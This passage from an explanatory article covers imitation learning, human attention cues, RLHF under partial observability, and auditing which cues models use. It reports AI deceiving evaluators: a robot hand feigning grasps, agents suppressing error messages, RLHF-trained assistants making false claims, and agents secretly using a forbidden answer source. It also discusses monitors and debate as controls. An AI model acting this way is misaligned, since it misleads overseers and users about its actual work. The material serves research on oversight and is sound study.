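| The same, but also trained to copy the operator's speed | 77.5% |

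The robot performed worse with the network that received the planned action than it would have without any corrections. In many failed attempts, the gripper hovered over the target, making small adjustments until time ran out. As the last row shows, a robot that imitates an operator's exact movements also learns, unintentionally, to be slow. Operators often slow down for fine adjustments, more because of the remote control than because of the task.

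On a real robot that had to push plugs into sockets, two hours of takeovers raised success from 10% to 53%. Retraining the large model on the same takeovers with HG-DAgger raised it only to 20%. Each figure comes from 30 trials.

The safeguard probably depends on the network being small. The large model plans its action from mostly the same images, so a more powerful network could infer much of that action and go back to subtracting it.

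The researchers also tried corrections with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that they could access only through prompts. In the next prompt, they included the robot's position when the operator took over and when she handed back control. Two or three takeovers were often enough to end a particular kind of failure, although Astra still had to guess why she had stepped in.

### Marking what matters

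A teacher who knows the reason can provide it along with the demonstration. Suppose a robot learns to pick up a coffee cup, and in every demonstration a bowl stands 20 cm to the left of the cup. The robot could compute where to reach in many ways:

reach = w × (cup's position) + (1 − w) × (bowl's position + 20 cm)

Every value of w fits the demonstrations perfectly, but only w = 1 still works if someone moves the bowl. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, in *CIVIL*, prove a general version of this and let the human teacher resolve the ambiguity. Before a demonstration, she sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter. While demonstrating, she can also say things like "pick up the cup".

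A vision model finds the objects the teacher has marked or mentioned, and the system blacks out the rest of each image. The robot first learns the task from these masked images, and part of its internal summary must also match the positions of the markers. A second network then learns to produce the same summary from the full images, so the robot needs no markers or instructions when it works alone. The researchers also edit the markers out of the training images, because the robot might otherwise learn to look for them.

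In *CIVIL* (2025), robots trained with markers and spoken instructions did better than robots trained by cloning and several other methods, especially in situations unlike the demonstrations. People took less than 15 seconds to attach the markers for a coffee-making task, and the advantage remained when both groups of robots got the same amount of the teacher's time. In a survey, users found the markers and spoken instructions intuitive.

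The method assumes that people mark everything they rely on. If the teacher doesn't mark an object she relies on unconsciously, the system blacks it out, and the robot loses a cue that ordinary cloning would have left in the picture. The robot also can't learn from a mark alone which of an object's properties matters. If the teacher marks a mango, she could be relying on its colour, size or wrinkles.

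People can also mark what doesn't matter. Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed a way to train on such marks in 2017:

loss = prediction error + λ · Σ A_i · (∂ŷ/∂x_i)²

Here x_i is a pixel, and A_i is 1 if a person has marked it irrelevant and 0 otherwise. In this simplified form, the derivative measures how much the prediction ŷ would change if that pixel changed slightly, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for that sensitivity. They tested the idea on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network relied on the square, while a network trained with the penalty used the digit itself.

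Marking irrelevant features is useful for a teacher who can't say which features she relies on, because she may still know some that she doesn't. A radiologist who can't describe a suspicious texture can still mark the metal letters on an X-ray as irrelevant. But she might also mark the healthy-looking tissue, which Evans and colleagues found contributes to radiologists' hunches. The penalty for using marked areas also can't separate two cues in the same place, such as the colour of a mango's peel and its wrinkles.

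### Training with records of gaze

Marking things takes deliberate effort, whereas people look at what they are doing anyway. An eye tracker gives the point where the teacher was looking, and developers turn it into a gaze map, an image that is brightest at that point and fades around it. They can use the map in the training loss:

loss = imitation error + λ · (mismatch between the model's attention and the gaze map)

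Or they can put the gaze into the input, for example by drawing a mark on the image where the teacher looked.

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) take the first approach in *GABRIL*. They recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games. Each gaze map also includes fainter spots for where the person looked just before and just after that moment, because people remember what they have seen and often look at things before acting on them. The model's attention is measured as the strength of activity at each location in its last image-processing layer, and the mismatch is the squared difference between this attention map and the gaze map.

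They also tested each game with the previous action shown on the screen, the kind of misleading symbol de Haan and colleagues used. Gaze raised scores over cloning by an average of 13% in the normal games and 27% in those with the symbol. The best competing method that used gaze in the loss gained 5% and 13%, respectively. We would expect the larger gain with the symbol if gaze steers the model away from it, since players had no reason to look there.

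Gaze only partly undid the damage. In the game DemonAttack, cloning scored 734 without the symbol and 263 with it, and adding gaze raised the score with the symbol to 437. In 11 of the 15 games, the model trained with gaze and the symbol scored lower than plain cloning without the symbol. Developers should remove a shortcut like this if they know about it, so gaze is more useful for shortcuts they don't know about.

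In a driving simulator, using gaze data improved the driving score by about 8% on both familiar and unfamiliar routes, though the test included only one trained model per method. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method isn't designed to stop a model from repeating its past actions. That problem arises over time, and a gaze map only distinguishes between places.

*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested gaze on a much larger scale with real robots. Twenty people gave 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks while watching the robot's camera images on a screen with an eye tracker, so their gaze referred to images that the robot also received. Training nudged π0.5's attention towards where the operator had looked, and the robot needed no eye tracker afterwards. Over 18 tasks with 100 trials each, the average success rate rose from 48.1% to 58.6%, with gains on every task.

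This improvement may not have come from avoiding shortcuts. Half of the trials used familiar scenes and the other half used altered ones, for example with objects moved or new ones added. When the scene changed, success fell by 15.5 percentage points without gaze and by 16.5 with it. A model that had stopped relying on irrelevant surroundings should have lost less. Gaze may mainly have helped the robot find small objects and the right places to touch.

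On six of the tasks, Pani and colleagues also varied what the attention had to match and how strongly:

| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| No attention target | 59.5% |
| Recorded gaze, weak (λ = 0.001) | 73.5% |
| Recorded gaze, stronger (λ = 0.01) | 58.0% |
| Recorded gaze, very strong (λ = 10) | 38.0% |
| Places that another model expected people to look | 67.2% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
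| Whole image equally | 49.5% |

Giving gaze too much weight is worse than giving it none, perhaps because the robot also needs things the operator wasn't looking at in that moment. A general model of where people look could provide more than half of the gain. The operator's own gaze added another six points, and any benefit from an unreported cue that the general model doesn't predict would have to be part of those six.

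Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Prompts*, put gaze into the input. Their operators wore a virtual-reality headset that tracked their eyes, and the researchers drew a crosshair on each training image where the operator had looked. A small separate network learned to predict the gaze from recent images and the instruction, so that it could draw the crosshair when the robot worked alone. They compared this with ordinary training of π0 and with a version that used the same gaze in the loss, in 50 trials per task:

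| Task | No gaze | Gaze in the loss | Gaze drawn on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls of the named colour | 38% | 60% | 72% |
| Stack cubes in order | 30% | 44% | 52% |
| Clear a table | 16% | 8% | 44% |
| Fold a towel | 42% | 20% | 44% |
| Put a paper roll on a spindle | 18% | 44% | 72% |
| Catch a rolling ball | 14% | 24% | 52% |
| Average | 26.3% | 33.3% | 56.0% |

The comparison may understate how well the loss works, because Zhou and colleagues reused the weight λ from an earlier study, and GazeAct's results suggest that the right weight makes a large difference.

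When the researchers removed the crosshair while the robot was stacking bowls, success fell from 72% to 58%. This suggests that the robot used the crosshair, although a difference of seven trials in 50 could be chance. The success rate was still well above the 38% of the robot trained without gaze, so much of the benefit seems to come from what the model learned during training. A robot that follows the crosshair depends on a second network's prediction of where a person would look, and the researchers haven't studied when that prediction is wrong despite high confidence.

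The ball task shows that people's gaze can convey where to act without their having to explain, or even know, how they chose the place. A crosshair on the ball's current position was no help, with 12% success. Placing it where a simple calculation predicted the ball would be about half a second later gave 38%, and placing it where a human was predicted to look gave 52%. Almost a second before their arms began to move, the operators were already looking near the place where they would meet the ball.

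In the 2023 thesis *Capturing Tacit Knowledge of Experts through the Study of Visual Attention*, Armengol Urpí tested gaze in image classification. When there were few training images, a network given maps of people's attention along with the images and their labels did significantly better than a network without the maps. With many images, a network has a better chance of finding the informative places by itself.

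### When the teacher cannot name the cue

If the sorter mentions a cue as soon as someone asks about a particular mango, the developers can interview her first and then have her mark the cue. If she has no word for the cue but can pick out the fruit that has it, she can still put that fruit in order, which is all a feature trace requires.

If she is unaware of the cue, marking is risky because the robot learns only from what she believes she uses. Her decisions are more dependable, since they reflect the cue whether or not she knows about it. She has to make them while holding the fruit rather than viewing it on a screen. Somebody also has to choose mangoes for which the likely cues point to different decisions, because waiting for the robot's mistakes turns up too few of these mangoes. Corrections that fit none of the robot's features can also show developers that a cue is missing before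 anyone knows what it is.

Gaze can help if the cue is visible and in a different place from the shortcut, as may be the case when a radiologist studies a scan with metal letters in the corner. The sorter looks at the mango whether she is judging its colour or its firmness, and she may not look at it at all while she tests it with her thumb. Eye-tracking data would therefore do little to teach the robot to prefer firmness to colour.

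Pressure sensors might do better. Dai and colleagues suggest that people could also use them during demonstrations to show a robot how hard to grip. A sensor on the sorter's thumb would record what she feels without her having to describe it. But their method trains the robot to predict the sensor's readings from its own camera images, so a robot with no sense of touch would probably learn to predict firmness from the colour of the peel.

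## Ratings from a judge who sees less than the agent does

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by having people judge video clips of its attempts. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to grasp the ball. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains that the researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

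The judges were right to prefer a grasp, but from their camera angle a near miss looked the same, so the agent could earn good ratings without grasping the object. When the teacher knows more than the agent, by contrast, the agent has to guess.

The training method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers also use for chatbots. It has three steps, which repeat:

1. The agent acts, and a person picks the better of two samples of its behaviour.
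2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give samples scores that predict the person's choices.
3. The agent learns by trial and error to get high scores from the reward model.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. They collected feedback on only about 0.1% of the agent's interactions. A reward model trained on this feedback scores everything else, so any mistake it has learned from the judge affects those scores too.

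### Rating what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe the problem mathematically. The agent passes through a sequence of situations s⃗, which has a true value G(s⃗) to the judge. She receives only an observation o⃗ = O(s⃗) and forms a belief B(s⃗ | o⃗), a probability for each sequence that might have occurred. She then values what she observed at the average under that belief:

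(B·G)(o⃗) = Σ B(s⃗ | o⃗) · G(s⃗)

When she compares two observations, she prefers the first with probability

P(o⃗ ≻ o⃗′) = σ(β · [(B·G)(o⃗) − (B·G)(o⃗′)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and β measures how consistently she picks the one she values more. Ordinary RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model therefore learns G_obs(s⃗) = (B·G)(O(s⃗)), give or take a constant. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

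J_obs(π) = E[G_obs(s⃗)]

averaged over the sequences that π produces. The judge wants the policy that maximises J(π) = E[G(s⃗)].

Suppose an agent repairs faults in a computer system, and the judge sees only a log. She values a repair at 1 and an unrepaired fault at 0, whether or not the log shows an error message. When the log is clean, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent repaired the fault and a 10% chance that it left the fault and suppressed the message.

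| What the agent does | Log | True value | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the fault | Clean | 1 | 0.9 |
| Leaves the fault and suppresses the message | Clean | 0 | 0.9 |
| Leaves the fault and lets the message appear | Error | 0 | 0 |

Her ratings can't distinguish the repair from the silent failure, however many she gives. If one repair attempt in five fails, the wrong agent even gets the higher average rating. An agent that attempts every repair and lets the error messages appear averages 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that repairs nothing and suppresses every message averages 0.9.

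The judge's 90% may have been accurate when training began. As the agent learns to suppress messages, a clean log becomes weaker evidence of a repair, but she may keep trusting it as before. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs would equal J for a judge who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, but such a judge could work out how good the policy was without seeing any logs.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

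The judge can value a sequence too highly or not highly enough:

E⁺(s⃗) = max(0, G_obs(s⃗) − G(s⃗))
E⁻(s⃗) = max(0, G(s⃗) − G_obs(s⃗))

Ē⁺ and Ē⁻ are the averages of these errors under a policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if its Ē⁺ and J_obs are both higher, meaning that the judge overestimates it more and also rates it higher. The agent that only suppresses messages does this, and so did the robot hand.

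A policy shows overjustification compared with another policy if the judge underestimates it less (lower Ē⁻) but it performs worse (lower J). Suppose a more suspicious judge thinks a clean log means a repair only 30% of the time. The agent can attach a long report that proves the repair, but reading it reduces the repair's value to her by 0.2. She rates a repair with the report at 0.8 and one without it at 0.3, although the repair without it is worth 1, so training will favour the report. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

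They prove that if a policy maximises J_obs but not J, it shows at least one of these failures relative to any truly optimal policy that doesn't maximise J_obs. The reason is that the judge's errors account for the whole difference between the two objectives:

J_obs(π) = J(π) + Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

The trained policy has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the truly optimal policy. It must therefore have a higher Ē⁺, which makes it deceptively inflating, or a lower Ē⁻, which makes it overjustifying.

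The proof assumes that each situation always produces the same observation, that the judge chooses according to the formula above, and that training finds the best policy for the reward it learns. Real people are less regular, and Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. The theorem doesn't establish how much value is lost or that training on partial observations always goes wrong. The term "deceptive" here implies nothing about what the agent intends.

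### Working back from the judge's beliefs

If developers know what the judge believed happened, they can apply her rating to that instead of to what the agent did. Lang and Forré's *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses the example of the robot hand. If a person approves of the hand because she thinks it is holding the ball, her approval shows that she values holding the ball, so developers can reward actual grasps.

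This doesn't always recover her values. Let r be the value of a repair, h the value of a hidden failure and v the value of a visible one. For simplicity, suppose the judge gives numbers instead of comparisons. Her ratings of a clean log and an error log give two equations:

0.9r + 0.1h = 0.9
v = 0

The true values, r = 1 and h = 0, satisfy the first equation, but so do r = 0 and h = 9. An agent trained on the second pair would leave every fault and suppress every message. More ratings wouldn't help, because lowering r by 1 and raising h by 9 never changes her ratings. Lang and colleagues call this remaining freedom the ambiguity.

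Lang and Forré think people rarely form probabilities over whole sequences of events. They instead model a judge who thinks in features, such as "the fault is gone", and adds up the value of each. If all she cares about is whether the fault is gone, hidden and visible failures have the same value f:

0.9r + 0.1f = 0.9
f = 0

Now r must be 1, which removes the ambiguity. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the judge's beliefs about the observations she rates, taken together, cover every combination of features that can occur. This model is complete only because she rates both kinds of log, since clean logs alone would give only one equation.

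This solution works only if the message doesn't matter in itself. Many judges would mind an agent hiding its failures, so hiding would need its own value, and the ambiguity would return.

Developers also have to know her beliefs at least roughly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the values. If the developers thought she trusted clean logs 80% of the time instead of 90%, they would calculate r as 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, which still favours repairs. But they also need a record that shows whether the agent repaired the fault, because knowing that the judge values repairs doesn't help if the training system can't detect them either.

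In four small simulations with an artificial judge, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that modelled the judge's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings had left the values ambiguous.

Nobody can list all the features a real judge uses, especially when her preferences go beyond any criteria she could write down. Lang and Forré show that a different set of features also works if it can represent every combination of values and resulting ratings that is consistent with the judge's true belief model. They suggest taking such features from the internal workings of a large AI model, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

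### What judges with limited information reward

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants that could see products' features when the customer couldn't. A language model played the customer and judged the assistant. One assistant trained on judgments made straight after the conversation, and another on judgments made after the customer had learned something about how the purchase turned out. Two hundred people then shopped with one assistant or the other:

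| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted buying | 64% | 23% |

Buying nothing had a value of 0, so on average people would have done better not to shop with the first assistant. Their immediate ratings barely reflected this. However, people only tested the assistants, and the judge during training was simulated.

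*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such assistants claimed that the cheapest product had a feature the customer wanted. When the assistant had no information about the feature, it made this claim 20.9% of the time before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also estimated the assistant's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. After RLHF, these beliefs seemed about as accurate as before but affected its claims much less.

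The evidence on judges with limited time is weaker. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to check answers about long stories and solutions to programming problems. The paper reported that RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Fluri, Chandna and Carroll examined the original paper's code and found that the reward model for the story questions never received the story. The model answering the questions received an extract that was usually too short to determine the answer. When they supplied the full stories and made other changes, including using a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

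A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes the original researchers' reply that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people with no time to read it. That is reasonable to study, but it makes the experiment a test of a judge who can't check anything. The missing text may not be the whole explanation, because withholding the stories again kept the newer model from learning much, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Fluri and colleagues didn't repeat the study with people.

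An automated judge can also have a limited view. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes training agents to operate a computer, using a judge that sees only the instruction and the final screenshot. When the judge wrongly accepts a failed attempt, training reinforces that attempt. The researchers measured how often the judge was wrong on each operating system and adjusted the rewards to compensate. But the judge answers yes or no, so within one operating system the adjustment only changes the reward for each answer. A real success still can't score higher than a failure that leaves the same screenshot.

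### Letting the judge see more

The white lines around the robot hand were an easy way to improve the judge's view. Another way is to wait for the outcome, as in the shopping study. The advantage is that once the customer has opened the box, the assistant can't mislead her about what is in it. When outcomes are slow or dangerous, Liang and colleagues propose simulating them. The simulation may be wrong, but the assistant gains nothing from misleading the customer if its claims don't influence the simulation.

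Full inspection is often too expensive, so developers might check only some cases. If the judge of the repair agent examines the system itself after one job in ten, attempting repairs becomes more rewarding than never trying. But the agent still has a reason to hide failed attempts, because a hidden failure earns 0.9 in the nine out of ten cases she doesn't check, while an honest one earns 0. To make hiding unprofitable, she would have to score the hidden failures she discovers below −8.1, the point at which the expected penalty (0.1 × 8.1) equals the expected gain (0.9 × 0.9).

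In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a second AI model, a monitor, review everything the agent did. They gave three small language models questions to research and access to a source of correct answers that the models were forbidden to use. Before training, the models used the source for fewer than 1% of questions. After training that rewarded only the final answer, the models used it for over 99%, and in 5% to 15% of cases they also presented what they found there as ordinary search results.

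A monitor that stayed the same throughout training reduced use of the source to 37% in the largest agent, but barely changed it in the other two. When the monitor kept learning along with the agent, use fell to about zero in all three. The agents then answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without the source, compared with 16% to 33% before training. A smaller monitor worked equally well with the largest agent.

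The monitor had to quote evidence from the record for each accusation, and another model checked whether the quotation supported it. When the researchers removed an automatic check that the quoted words appeared in the record, use of the forbidden source went back to almost 100%. The method also depends on the record showing the misconduct. Here it did so whenever an agent opened the forbidden source, but a monitor reading the repair agent's log would do no better than the judge.

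### Asking the agent what it knows

The agent often has the information that the judge lacks, so she could ask it whether it repaired the fault. But she can't check the answer either. If she rewards answers she believes, training favours a convincing "yes" for the same reason it favours a clean log.

Researchers use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the problem of getting a truthful answer, which Lang and colleagues describe as unsolved. The shopping assistants give some reason for hope, because their multiple-choice answers still reflected facts they ignored in their sales talk. A developer might therefore learn more by questioning an agent outside the conversation that earns its reward. But if those answers also affect the reward, the agent has a reason to slant them too. The agent may also represent the situation in terms that don't correspond to the judge's, so even an honest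 answer could need translating.

### Giving the judge an assistant

A judge can also see everything and still be unable to evaluate it. Lang and Forré give the example of a mathematical proof that the judge can read in full but can't check. Voudouris and colleagues list limited attention and limited expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision. An AI assistant might help with both.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini for factual accuracy. The AI judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for the people's majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were more accurate, at 71.3% to the AI's 60.5%. Using people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

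Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the raters could also see search results and quotations the AI had found. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence led them to trust the AI too much. As the raters gained practice, even the evidence alone stopped helping, so developers would need to keep testing whether an assistant is still useful.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports less encouraging results from 3,957 questions on topics such as unsafe plans and deceptive behaviour. People working alone were right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%. They made different mistakes, so someone who knew which of the two to trust on each question would have reached 78.0%.

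The researchers tried two kinds of assistance. One offered people three possible answers with reasons, and the other divided the question into parts and filled in many of them. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% and 64.5%. But on questions that the AI got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the first kind and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the second. The researchers didn't design the comparison to isolate the effect of assistance, but the drops are large and occur on the questions where a human judge is most useful. Automatic rules for choosing between the human answer and the AI's did no better on average than always using whichever was more accurate overall.

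In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The study measured the judges' beliefs beforehand, so prior knowledge doesn't explain the gain. AI judges weaker than the debaters didn't correct themselves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about using weaker judges' verdicts as rewards. It also cites earlier research in which debate did best of four oversight games, although success in all four fell as the supervised system became stronger.

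The hardest case is work that even experts can't reliably assess, such as deciding whether a new AI system is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human approval of such work doesn't indicate that it is correct, and that debate may not solve the problem because it has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on each other. For instance, if two debaters and an assistant all rely on the same log, the judge learns little more from their agreement than she would from reading the log herself.

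## Finding out which cue a model has learned

A robot with a camera and a pressure sensor agrees with the mango sorter on 97% of the fruit. The sorter judges by firmness and is nearly always right, but the developers can't tell from the score whether the robot judges by firmness too. Some ways of finding out require a guess about which other cues it might be using. Others require an expert's time, access to the network's internal activity, or right answers from a source other than the sorter.

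### Making two cues disagree

If the developers suspect that the robot uses colour, they can pick out 10 soft green mangoes and 10 hard yellow ones and have the sorter press and label each one. These are conflict cases, because firmness and colour suggest different labels. Suppose the sorter mislabels 2% of fruit at random. A robot that goes by firmness will usually agree with her on 19 or 20 of the 20, and a robot that goes by colour will usually agree on none or one. The two robots would usually get the same score on 20 randomly chosen mangoes, because conflict cases are rare.

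The test needs both kinds of mango, because the robot may be following neither simple rule:

| Soft green mangoes | Hard yellow mangoes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | Not ready | The robot goes by firmness |
| Not ready | Ready | It goes by colour |
| Not ready | Not ready | It requires both softness and yellow peel, or rejects unusual fruit |
| Ready | Ready | Either cue is enough for it |

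A robot that rejects all 20 would get a perfect score if the developers tested it only on hard yellow mangoes.

Twenty cases are enough to show whether the robot is using firmness or colour, but not to show that it is reliable. Even if it follows firmness in all twenty, the developers can be 95% confident only that it does so in at least 86% of similar cases. To raise the 86% to 99%, they would need about 300 cases, with the robot following firmness in every one.

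The chosen fruit should also be ordinary in other respects. If all the soft green mangoes are Kents, the robot may be reacting to the variety. The developers can avoid this by editing the recordings to pair the picture of a yellow mango with the pressure reading from a hard green one, which leaves the picture unchanged.

### Judges with perfect scores

Xing and colleagues created conflict cases for robots by swapping camera viewpoints. Xu and Gao (2026) found that the method also works on text. Their paper, *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examines tests of AI judges, which are language models that read the step-by-step log of another AI system's failed attempt at a task and name the step where it went wrong.

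One set of 311 logs came from a system that plays a text-based game. The test's makers caused each failure by inserting an instruction into the system's prompt at one step, so they knew which step was faulty. But in 310 of the logs, the faulty step was also the last one with written reasoning. Anyone who picked that last step would be right 99.7% of the time without reading any of the text.

Xu and Gao trained each of two small models twice on the labels, and the resulting judges scored 99.7% to 100% on new tasks. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 58.8%. Xu and Gao then had another model write plausible reasoning for the empty steps after the error, leaving the error in place.

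| Judge | Points lost when text was added |
|---|---|
| Smaller trained model (1.5 billion parameters) | 97.7 and 99.0 |
| Larger trained model (8 billion) | 35.7 and 30.9 |
| The larger model before training | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.0 |
| Word classifier that reads each step alone | 9.0 |

The word classifier has no information about where the reasoning stops, so its loss roughly measures how much harm the new text does by itself. The rest of the trained judges' losses must come mainly from their reliance on the stopping point.

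The trained judges rarely moved their answers to the new stopping point at the end of the log, although we might expect a judge that relies on the stopping point to do so. At most 26 of 310 answers moved to the final step, and most of the wrong answers fell between the error and the end. If Xu and Gao had counted only answers that followed the cue, they would have concluded that none of the four judges relied on it, so it is safer to measure the drop in accuracy as well.

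The kind of edit also matters. When the researchers filled the empty steps with one generic sentence instead, the losses of the trained and untrained judges overlapped. A developer who tried only that edit could have missed the problem.

### Looking for suspects

Developers can use conflict cases to test whether a model relies on a cue they already suspect. To find cues to test, they can train a simple model on part of the input. For the mango robot, they could black out the fruit in every picture and see whether a network can still predict the sorter's choices. If it can, something about the trays, the lighting or her hand reveals those choices.

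The word classifier in Xu and Gao's audit found the faulty step in all 311 logs, although it never compared one step with another. It gave the most weight to common words such as "already", "so" and "now". The wording of the logs was therefore a second shortcut, in addition to the stopping point. A judge that ignored the stopping point could still have scored well without checking whether a step contradicted the ones before it.

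A simple model can show that a shortcut exists, but not that the trained model uses it. GPT-4.1 could have scored nearly 100% by following either shortcut, so its score of 58.8% is good evidence that it followed neither consistently.

The simple model's mistakes are also useful, because they are ready-made conflict cases. In another set of 163 failures, a word classifier misclassified 81. GPT-4.1 got 46 of those right, so it must have been using something the classifier did not. The 311 game logs provided almost no such cases, because the stopping-point rule failed on only one log and the word classifier on none. When a shortcut works that well, developers have to build the conflict cases themselves.

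### Comparing mistakes

Two judges who use the same cue should tend to make the same mistakes. Biederman and Shiffrar relied on this when they compared instructed novices with professional chick sexers, and researchers now compare AI models with people in much the same way. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both are right about a case or both are wrong. The expected agreement is what we would see if their mistakes were unrelated. For two observers who are each right 90% of the time, it is

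0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If they actually agree on 94% of cases, κ = (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67. They are then both wrong in about seven of every 100 cases, compared with one expected by chance.

As in the chick study, the right answers have to come from somewhere other than the teacher. For the mango sorter, the developers could use what the shop's customers accepted.

Kappa can distinguish judges whose scores are identical. GPT-4.1 and the word classifier each judged 82 of the 163 failures correctly, but only 36 of those were the same. Their κ was −0.13, meaning they shared slightly fewer mistakes than chance would predict. They differed largely because some errors had been inserted by researchers and others had arisen naturally. The classifier found 66% of the inserted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. This suggests that the classifier was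 picking up the wording of inserted errors, although the two types of error also came from different kinds of task.

Current image models share some mistakes with people, but fewer than people share with each other. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with 153 people on 960 questions about images. The highest agreement (κ) between a model and a group of viewers was about 0.4. Agreement between one person and the majority of the others reached 0.63 when everyone knew the question beforehand and could take their time. *LAION-C* (2025), a test with unfamiliar kinds of image, found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people.

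The comparison needs more than one expert, because people differ a great deal. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested how people and models group visual elements, and found that κ for pairs of people averaged 0.49 but ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. A robot whose κ with one sorter is 0.4 might be about as similar to her as her colleagues are.

Developers should also run the model twice. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found that when models had to click on a point in an image, a second run repeated 64% to 83% of the first run's errors. Errors that repeat probably come from something the model has learned, and the rest are noise that lowers κ. A different model repeated only 29% to 48% of the first model's errors, so it gives a more useful second opinion than another run of the same model.

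### Why similar mistakes can mislead

A person and a model may both get a blurred photograph wrong, whatever cues they use, because it is hard to see. Kang and colleagues tested whether models' mistakes looked more like those of people who had studied an image at leisure or those of people who had seen it for 80 milliseconds. To check whether shared difficulty explained the resemblance, they shuffled each model's correct answers among questions that people had found about equally difficult. Of the 14 models that read the image and question together, nine resembled the unhurried viewers more than their shuffled answers did. The researchers don't take this as evidence that the models and the people work in the same way.

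Different cues can also fail on the same items. Suppose the sorter judges mangoes by softness and a robot judges them by smell, using a gas sensor. A mango straight from cold storage is firmer and gives off less scent than its ripeness would suggest, so both call it unready. If most of their mistakes involve chilled fruit, κ will be high even though they use different cues.

Different mistakes don't prove that the cues differ, either. In *HumanVQA*, the most accurate model answered 93.5% of questions correctly and people at best 81%. Three of the ten question sources supplied 76% of the questions that strong models got right and people got wrong. Questions from these three sources are often about small details in large pictures, and the details may have been too small to make out on the participants' screens. On those questions, the model and the people may have differed in what they could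 see (o_L and o_T) rather than in which features they would have used.

Kappa also becomes less informative as a model improves. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that kappa must approach 0 as the model's accuracy approaches 100%. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time and the model 99%. They can agree on at most 91% of cases, which happens when the expert also makes every mistake the model makes. They would agree on 89.2% by chance, so kappa can't exceed 0.17. Developers can use harder cases, where the model makes more mistakes, but it may rely on different cues in those cases.

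### Editing an image until the answer changes

Comparing a model's mistakes with an expert's can show that the two differ without showing how. For images, developers can narrow down the cue by having a second network alter a picture as little as possible until the model changes its answer. An expert then compares the altered picture, called a counterfactual image, with the original.

In 2023, Alex DeGrave and colleagues used this method to audit five AI systems that assess photographs of skin for melanoma. Two dermatologists examined the edited images and described what had changed. Some edits altered features that dermatologists use themselves, such as the pattern of pigment within a mole. Others altered the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the whole photograph, which shouldn't affect a diagnosis.

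The dermatologists didn't have to predict these cues. An expert who is asked what a model might be using has to think of the cue from among everything a picture contains. When she compares two nearly identical images, she only has to notice what differs. Similarly, the psychologists who studied chick sexing could see the difference in shape once Carlson had circled the bead.

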